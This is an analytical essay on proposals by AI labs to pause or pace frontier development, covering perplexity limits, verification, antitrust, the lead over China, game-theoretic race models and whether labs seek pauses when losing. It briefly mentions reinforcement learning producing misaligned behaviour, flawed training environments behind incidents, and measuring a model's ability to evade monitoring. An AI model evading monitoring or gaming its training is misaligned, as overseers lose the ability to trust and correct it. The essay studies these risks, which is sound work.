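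Kaplan also argued that labs could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse although the model was no weaker. He thought a limit on pretraining alone would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another problem from Anthropic's reply, which is that labs held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

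Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 70 on the same passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while the one that splits it into 140 has a loss of 0.50 and looks much closer to the limit. A limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic too early. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion.

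Kaplan therefore had a commercial reason to resist a simple perplexity limit, but his main objection doesn't depend on that motive because it rests on differences between OpenAI's own models. He suggested tracking three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thought these could work with Amodei's waiting period. They would be harder to game than loss alone, but labs would have more to argue about before agreeing on a limit.

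### Rivals must match

Anthropic's June post required the leading labs to take part in any pause, though Scientific American noted that the post was short on specifics. How hard this condition is to meet depends on who counts as a leading lab. If it covers only the few American companies at the frontier, a federal law could satisfy it, but if it covers every well-resourced developer in the world, one holdout would release everyone else from the pause.

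Requiring other labs to join makes sense for a pause, since a lab that stops alone may only change which lab is ahead. It makes less sense for less demanding measures. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait without asking other labs to follow. Labs could also adopt Pachocki's limits individually, as Kaplan points out, although this would be much easier for a lab far from the limit than for one about to reach it.

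In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose measures that a lab can take even if its competitors do not. Each lab would name the person responsible for every consequential decision and publish how long it spends building models and checking them. Neither step would slow a lab down or reveal what its models can do, so a lab that refused could not easily blame its competitors.

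### Compliance must be verifiable

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares what a regulator would need to know to enforce several different rules. To enforce a complete pause, the regulator would need to know that no computing power was being used to train or improve models. To make labs do their research with older models, it would need to know which model the researchers were using. To cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, it would need outside assessors to estimate that risk, which nobody can yet do reliably.

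Amodei's waiting period resembles the rule about older models, and an embedded evaluator with a company laptop could probably check it. Deciding what the rule covers is harder. Anthropic's version applies to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but a project that makes a model follow instructions better may serve both safety and capability. Someone would have to decide which projects count, and the lab would have an interest in the result.

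A perplexity limit would need a test text that no lab had trained on, and someone outside the labs would have to keep it. Evaluators could do this and run the test.

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders who find a violation at most labs can raise the alarm, even in public, but have no power to halt anything. They note that banks first accepted supervision voluntarily and that legislation made it compulsory only later. Amodei's plan follows the same path. Anthropic admits evaluators voluntarily, and he asks for a law to require them everywhere.

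Verification is much harder between countries. Anthropic offered the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, but training runs are much easier to hide than missiles.

A treaty that tried to get round this by monitoring only the very largest training runs, such as those above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, would probably miss many models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in early December that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer operations than that to train, in many cases far fewer.

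### Antitrust law must allow coordination

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the main AI labs agreed to improve their products more slowly, customers would get worse products than they would have under competition, which is the sort of harm the law is meant to prevent. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

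Agreements on speed carry the most legal risk and would also slow AI the most. Agreements on safety standards are less risky, because industries often write such standards together. Government encouragement, such as the White House accord in which labs agreed to develop safety standards, does not by itself exempt companies from the law.

Congress could remove the obstacle by granting an exemption, or it could impose the speed limit itself, so that the labs would not need an agreement. Each lab could also adopt the same limit without agreeing to it with the others, which is generally lawful, although publicly inviting rivals to do the same might attract regulators' attention.

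Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. This makes it hard for OpenAI to cite antitrust law later to justify delaying its own safeguards. His statement leaves open whether OpenAI could lawfully agree with Anthropic to limit the speed of AI development.

### The lead over China must survive

In January 2026, Puel recalls, Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September he thought labs could give up part of the American lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued in November that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back. He supported the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for that purpose.

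Gan cites estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader halted, the rival would need about a year to catch up.

The rival would need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months, presumably because it moves more slowly than the leader did over the same ground. For example, a rival moving at half the leader's speed takes 12 months to cover what took the leader six. At that pace, American labs could halt for about six months and keep half their lead, or for about 12 months and lose all of it. If the rival could match the leader's old pace, perhaps by copying its methods, a halt of four to eight months would use up the lead.

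Pacing uses up the lead more slowly. If the leader slowed to a quarter of its old speed while the rival continued at half the leader's old speed, a six-month lead would last two years. If the leader slowed only to half speed, the lead would not shrink.

| American labs' speed | How long a six-month lead lasts, if the rival moves at half the labs' old speed |
|---|---|
| Full halt | 12 months |
| A quarter of the old speed | 24 months |
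| Half the old speed | Indefinitely |

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work. Halting development for one year would use up the United States' entire lead, and halting for two would put it well behind. Two years of development at half speed would also gain one extra year, without reducing the lead. So if the United States has to keep its lead, pacing is better than a pause, which is the position Amodei takes.

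This depends on the rival's speed staying constant, and it probably won't. Chinese labs can also use AI to speed up their research, and the rule Amodei proposes would deliberately deny American labs some of that help. A legal wait might add six to nine months over six generations. That would fit within a year's allowance, but it would exceed the lead if the lead were really four months and the rival were fast.

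An agreement with China would relax this constraint, but Amodei's terms may put China off. He compares a speed limit to the treaties that capped missile numbers while "preserving each country's deterrent". Those treaties worked between roughly equal powers, whereas a speed limit combined with export controls would require China to accept second place and a shortage of advanced chips. China might still agree if it feared losing control of AI more than staying behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei calls the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

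### Which conditions will be tested?

A single federal law could meet three of the four conditions at once. It could bind every American frontier lab, give evaluators the right to inspect them, and spare the labs any agreement that might break antitrust law. If the conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all four would hold only one time in 16. Because one law could meet three of them, the odds would be better than that, and a lab that endorses such a law runs a real risk of having to obey it.

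A promise to stop if China stops carries much less risk than a promise to stop alone. Amodei thinks a joint pause is very unlikely, so he can support one without expecting to have to pause. He may be entirely sincere, since someone who believed that stopping alone would do harm would make the same promise. But for that reason, the promise is weak evidence of how much he would give up.

A lab takes a more demanding position if its only condition for slowing down is that American labs keep their lead over China, because outsiders can estimate that lead. If it is anywhere near four to eight months, American labs can slow down somewhat now without losing it, and competition with China is a reason to limit the slowdown's length but not to refuse it.

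No one can test OpenAI's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control until superintelligence is within reach, and even then people will disagree about what counts as surrender. A perplexity limit could be tested much sooner. If the labs set one at the top of Pachocki's window, OpenAI might reach it within months at the present rate, and would then have to show its safeguards or stop. Until the labs agree on a number, they can support the idea without giving anything up.

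## When does a lab gain from a slowdown?

Economists who model AI races have tried to work out when labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever a rival does. In several of their models, labs that care only about profit would slow down if they thought AI was dangerous enough and expected the right response from their rivals.

### The early race models

Much of this work goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a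 disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins with a working AI, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, with skill spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its care by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

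s = μ / (e × n)

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a care level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full care and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds if each of the two hostile teams learns its own skill level, or both teams' levels. When the teams know each other's skill, the stronger one always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead in skill allows, which is very little if the other team is close behind.

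These teams choose once and cannot react to one another, so no team can slow down in the hope that others will follow. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar one-off choice between spending on speed and on safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a similar result, which it calls the "suicide region".

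Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may support industry-wide rules partly out of self-interest, because such rules relieve the pressure to keep up by sacrificing safety.

### Fudenberg and Koh's model

In practice, labs watch one another and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), dated twelve days after Amodei's September essay, is about two firms that can do this. The economists ask when such firms would slow down purely for profit, without a government making them.

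At each moment, each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speed over time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard rate*, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet.

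A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

profit = exp(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's progress. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which is larger than α − β.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. They can pace together at speed g, which keeps them on the threshold and out of danger, or they can race together. For each unit of current profit, these choices are worth

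joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

joint racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

With α − β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, all per year, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. These numbers are arbitrary and keep the arithmetic simple. Joint pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 years of current profits. At a hazard of 0.02, roughly a 2% chance of disaster a year, joint racing is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.02), or 14.3 years, so the firms would rather race. At a hazard of 0.08, joint racing is worth 7.7 years, so they would rather pace. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.05, where the risk from racing exactly cancels its extra five percentage points of growth.

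### When do firms pace?

Both firms may prefer joint pacing and still end up racing. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no firm can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that the possible equilibria depend on where the hazard lies relative to two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, but permanent joint pacing from a level start is not.
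- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the economists replace it with the constant hazard that gives racing the same value.

The lower cutoff is the growth that each firm gives up when both slow from 1 to g. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up when it slows alone, which is more because its rival's progress still hurts it as much as before. If α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, each firm loses five percentage points of growth a year when both slow, and the leader loses ten when it slows alone. At a hazard of 0.08, the leader therefore gains from slowing only if its rival slows too.

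| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria if α = 0.20 and β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing |

Between the cutoffs, each firm would pace if it expected the other to pace, and race if it expected the other to race. Public statements might help here by giving each firm confidence that the other will pace. They would be useless if the firms were in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the other firm does.

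The range between the cutoffs widens when a rival's progress hurts a firm more. If α were 0.50 and β were 0.40, the upper cutoff would be 0.25. Two firms could then keep racing at a hazard of 0.20 a year, even though racing would be worth 4 to each of them and joint pacing would be worth 10.

Faster safety research favours pacing because it reduces the growth that a pacing firm gives up. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.04, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.05. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress comes to the firms' top speed.

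### Why the leader stops and the follower races

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader slows down or stops. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, so the leader controls the danger to both firms. The follower adds no danger by racing, and its profits grow as it closes the gap. The leader could keep its lead by carrying on, but it would risk losing everything, so it waits until the two firms are level, and from then on they pace together.

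Whether a leader gains from waiting depends on what the follower does after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead is exactly on the threshold. If the follower will pace once it has caught up, the leader's wait brings permanent safety. If the follower will keep racing, waiting is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. A leader that expects this will race, even though the difference is only about 1.5%.

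Evenly matched firms pause only if they have already passed the threshold. Models that are too capable for existing safeguards stay dangerous even while nobody is building new ones, so a pause lowers the risk only once safety has caught up. In the example with a hazard of 0.08, they would pause if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needed longer, they would race, because waiting would expose them to the same yearly risk without the growth. At a hazard of 0.20, they would wait up to a little over five years. A firm with a lead may race a bit further before it pauses, and it never pauses if safety is too far behind.

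Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and participants were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

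This evidence is weak. The researchers planned to test whether participants' choices depended on the level of risk and on their attitudes to risk, but the data supported neither prediction. They looked at race position afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Still, the experiment points to a gap in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a follower can race harmlessly because it is behind. A real lab that is behind might catch up by cutting corners.

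### Hidden models and distrust

So far each firm has been able to see exactly how capable the other is, but outsiders know little about real labs' internal models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can race in secret for that long. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lasting lead of (1 − g)L.

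Pacing fails however short the lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about eight years at a hazard of 0.08, two years at 0.06 and five months at 0.052. With α = 0.50 and β = 0.40, the limit at a hazard of 0.08 falls to about 17 months. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the firms are fierce rivals or only slightly prefer pacing.

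The economists note that embedded evaluators would shorten the lag by tracking models before release. A lab that wants a slowdown therefore has a commercial reason to accept evaluators itself and a stronger commercial reason to want them at rival labs.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with Hassabis and Amodei at Davos favouring a slowdown if their rivals joined. In the paper's model, a firm that stops cannot restart. When the hazard is low relative to the profits from going further, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, which is roughly what the two executives said.

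But a firm may fear that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If trust is low enough, the firms always race until disaster strikes. With more trust, they can both stop on an agreed date, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The faster news of a stop travels, the less a firm loses by waiting for it. In the paper's numerical example, at a middling level of trust, a simultaneous stop becomes impossible once the average delay in the news falls below a certain length. The delay has to fall to about a quarter of that length before any firm will stop first and rely on its rival to follow.

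If every lab promises to stop once its rivals have verifiably stopped, as Anthropic nearly did in June, each may end up waiting for the others. A common start date would not be enough to solve this, since each lab would still be tempted to wait and check that the others had stopped.

Information also did harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but there the harm came from teams learning how close the race was. Evaluators could perhaps avoid that harm by reporting whether a lab is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing what its models can do.

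For agreements between countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that computing power keeps growing during a pause. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster one country could advance if it secretly cheated, and the less time the other would have to respond. A long agreement may therefore need monitoring that gets stricter over time, or an earlier restart date.

### How much faster do labs go than they would together?

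*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the losses from competition. In its model, three labs go through a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Using more lets the lab finish sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

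When the labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. That rule is very close to a pause, at least at first, since it leaves capability research with 0.06% of computing power. It gives no weight to people outside the labs, who would presumably want at least as much caution.

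Labs race faster than the common rule for two reasons. Each ignores the harm that its own risk does to the other two, and each can improve its chance of the prize by getting ahead. Gan combines these in a *hurdle*, which is the amount by which an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under the common rule, the hurdle is r, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore needs each month of delay to add about 33 times as much safety as the labs would require if they decided together.

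| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If the labs first start counting all the harm they do, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the contest's share across these two orders is 65%.

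The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the harm it does behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

If only one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% of computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop just over a quarter as large as under the common rule. Races with more labs are also shorter and more dangerous. Two racing labs would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four would take under 15 months, with an 81% chance.

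Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which the labs agreed to safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord would not slow the race because each lab could still devote as much as it liked to capability research. Audits might lead the labs to do more safety work, but if all of them raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share for capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%.

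Complete openness would slow the labs as much as the common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its research on the shared hazard. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their releases would also help foreign competitors, which the model omits.

These figures are illustrative calibrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at that speed, so the model doesn't independently show that labs race this fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no contest would reproduce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.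 If safety knowledge didn't grow during the extra months, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

### Which labs should endorse a pause?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab that is level with its rival and on the threshold should back a binding slowdown for both if it thinks the hazard exceeds the growth they would give up, and oppose one otherwise. A lab that cared about losses beyond its own profits would back a slowdown at a lower hazard. So a lab that supports a binding law on pacing probably either thinks AI is quite dangerous or expects a benefit the model omits, such as protection from new competitors.

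A lab's position in the race should affect which kind of slowdown it prefers. A lab that is behind should favor a cap on capability, which stops the first lab to reach it, and oppose a halt for everyone, which would keep it behind. A leader that wants to preserve the ranking should prefer a halt or a rule that slows all labs proportionally. A lab therefore gives up more when it supports a rule that would end its own lead than when it asks a leading rival to wait.

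The models differ on whether a lab should stop alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the danger comes from the most capable lab, so a leader can remove it by stopping, for as long as its lead lasts. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. In Gan's model, each of the three labs accounts for a third of the danger, so if one stops, the other two can still produce most of it. The models make different assumptions about whether labs somewhat behind the frontier can also cause a catastrophe. If they can, Kaplan's argument that stopping alone would not help is fairly strong. If the danger lies mainly in building something more capable than anyone has built before, a lab with a clear lead could reduce it a lot by itself.

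Neither model shows how productive safety research is or who should give up computing power for it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a cap of about 1% a month on catastrophe risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. Meeting both limits would require safety research to be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity. Labs could also take computing power for safety from their customers instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that doing this early in the takeoff period could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers would lose about 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period.

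The racing models also assume that the labs agree about the danger. Suppose one lab in the worked example puts the hazard at 0.02 a year and the other puts it at 0.12. The first would want to race even if its rival offered to pace. The second would be willing to slow down for a while without any agreement if it were ahead. Evaluators could show each lab what the other had built, but the two might still disagree about how dangerous it was.

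## Do labs ask for a pause when they are losing the race?

A pause can give a lab that has fallen behind time to catch up, if it sets a cap that the leader reaches first. Cynics therefore suspect that labs call for a pause when they are losing.

Other cynics suspect the leading lab's motives, since it would keep its place in a full halt and could cut research spending while making money from its existing models. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026, first published by The Conversation) includes the suggestion that a pause would let overstretched labs focus on "profits over progress".

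To test either suspicion, we need to know where each lab stood when it spoke.

### Musk in 2023

Musk's signature on the 2023 letter is the best example of a lab asking for a pause because it was behind. According to Verdict, he incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and signed the letter on 22 March. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) reported that by mid-April he had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter. When Musk announced xAI that July, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival start-up Inflection AI and a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune (2023) that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a pause while speeding up his own effort.

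The letter's terms suited Musk well. They ruled out training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, which would have kept OpenAI from training a successor. X.AI had no model, so it could have worked at full speed throughout the pause without breaking the terms.

But a six-month pause would not have given Musk enough time to catch up. xAI's first model, released in November 2023, eight months after he had set up the company, was still weaker than GPT-4. Musk had also been warning the public about AI since 2014, long before he had a lab to protect. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, most of whom had no lab.

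Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a public model as good as GPT-4 in March 2023, so a cap at that level would have given them time to catch up too. But Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the letter. Musk had little to lose by signing because he was behind, but being behind evidently wasn't enough to make a lab leader sign.

### Musk in 2026

If Musk wanted time to catch up, he had the most reason to ask for it in early 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by February half of xAI's founding team had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). Yet he did not join the industry's calls for a slowdown until September.

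By then his lab had recovered. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only three Anthropic models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). OpenAI released a new model the next day, so SpaceXAI may not have stayed in second place. Musk conceded that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI". In August Banks (2026), a newsletter writer, judged that SpaceXAI had caught up with OpenAI. Musk had therefore said nothing about a slowdown while he was behind several rivals, and backed one when he was behind only one.

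SpaceXAI was also the only lab Mowshowitz called "conspicuously missing" from the July letter. Musk's view of government may explain its absence better than his place in the race. The signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort, whereas Musk had said the week before that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was safe to release. He wanted competitors to have a week or two of early access to one another's models, with the government stepping in only if a lab ignored a problem (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

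Early access would be useful to a lab in second place, because it could study the leader's models before the public did. But it would also expose Grok to everyone else. Musk also had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026) reported that SpaceX leases data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and signed up Reflection AI, a start-up building open-weight models, for $150 million a month. If these customers trained fewer models, they might rent less capacity. It is therefore hard to tell whether a slowdown would serve Musk's interests, and his statement that "Dario is right" doesn't reveal much about how he weighed them.

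### Anthropic's lead

Anthropic, the lab that has asked for a slowdown most often and in most detail, was winning by valuation and revenue when it called for a pause mechanism in June 2026. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to Dawn (2026). *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts its second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

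In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), by contrast, thinks that Amodei believes what he writes, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that all his proposals benefit Anthropic.

A lead frozen by a pause could be worth a lot. Many companies have barely begun to use today's models, so a lab could keep finding customers without improving its product. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, says that if model progress stopped, revenue would "almost certainly continue to grow for a while". Amodei made a similar point at a Salesforce conference in September. He said that even under a freeze, companies would be using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). A leading lab that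 planned to live off its existing models might say this, but so might anyone trying to persuade the industry that it can afford to slow down.

Anthropic also fits this pattern, since it did not join the 2023 letter when it was behind but spoke up for a pause once it was ahead. According to Dawn, the safety pledge it weakened in February 2026 no longer requires it to withhold a risky model when a rival has nearly caught up. Its willingness to wait therefore depends on having a lead. But a lab sincerely worried about safety could adopt the same policy, because waiting does little good if a rival is about to release a similar model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a leader that cares only about profit will wait for its follower if the danger is high enough.

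The difficulty for the frozen-lead argument is that a leader who believes in recursive self-improvement expects to pull away. In June Anthropic estimated that AI's ability to complete tasks on its own was doubling about every four months. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival. At that rate its models have 2.8 times the rival's ability. If AI-run research then cut the doubling time to two months, the same six-month lead would be worth a factor of eight. A slowdown that prevented the acceleration would hold Anthropic at 2.8. So a freeze appeals most to a leader who thinks it is about to be caught, and Anthropic has been telling everyone that it expects something quite different. (It could be lying, of course. But then it would have to be lying to its investors too.)

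Anthropic also did not behave like a company turning from research to profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after buying $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. By November it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

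That half comes to about $108 billion a year. Anthropic's *run rate*, meaning its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay those bills. Some of the computing power will serve customers, who would remain during a freeze, so Anthropic could still shift toward making a profit, but it wasn't doing so in the months around Amodei's essay.

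### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI looks more like a lab that was losing the race. Its revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and its losses widened, while Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. OpenAI then endorsed the July letter, and Altman backed pacing in September.

However, OpenAI's position was improving between those two statements. It told investors that growth had picked up after it launched new models in July, according to PYMNTS. By late August its revenue run rate had passed $40 billion, compared with $13 billion a year earlier, although Anthropic's had reached $65 billion. Revenue may understate OpenAI's position, because it had stronger unreleased models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that summer that OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and related fields.

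OpenAI's language became firmer as its sales recovered. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote days before Amodei's essay that the company would support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This also suggests that Altman did not go far beyond his company's position when he endorsed pacing on 12 September. He later added that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

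OpenAI's November proposal to cap capability is closer to what a lab that is behind would ask for. But OpenAI could reach Pachocki's range within months, and a lab trying to slow a rival would want a limit that it was not about to reach itself.

Position in the race doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic changed their stances, because they swapped places but both moved toward supporting a slowdown. In 2023 OpenAI was ahead, and Altman rejected the six-month pause. In 2026 it was behind Anthropic, and he wanted everyone to slow down. Over the same three years Anthropic went from behind to ahead, and it too moved from staying out of a pause to asking for a slowdown. Someone could say that OpenAI wants to catch up and Anthropic wants to stay in front, but if both explanations are allowed, any pattern of statements would fit. A simpler explanation is that the models both labs were building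 had become far more capable.

Google also trailed Anthropic and had no model above Grok 4.5 in the early July ranking. On 14 July Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Testing would give Google time to catch up only if the leader's models failed, and Google's own models would also have to pass. Hassabis had already said in January that he would support a universal pause.

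### Meta's dissent

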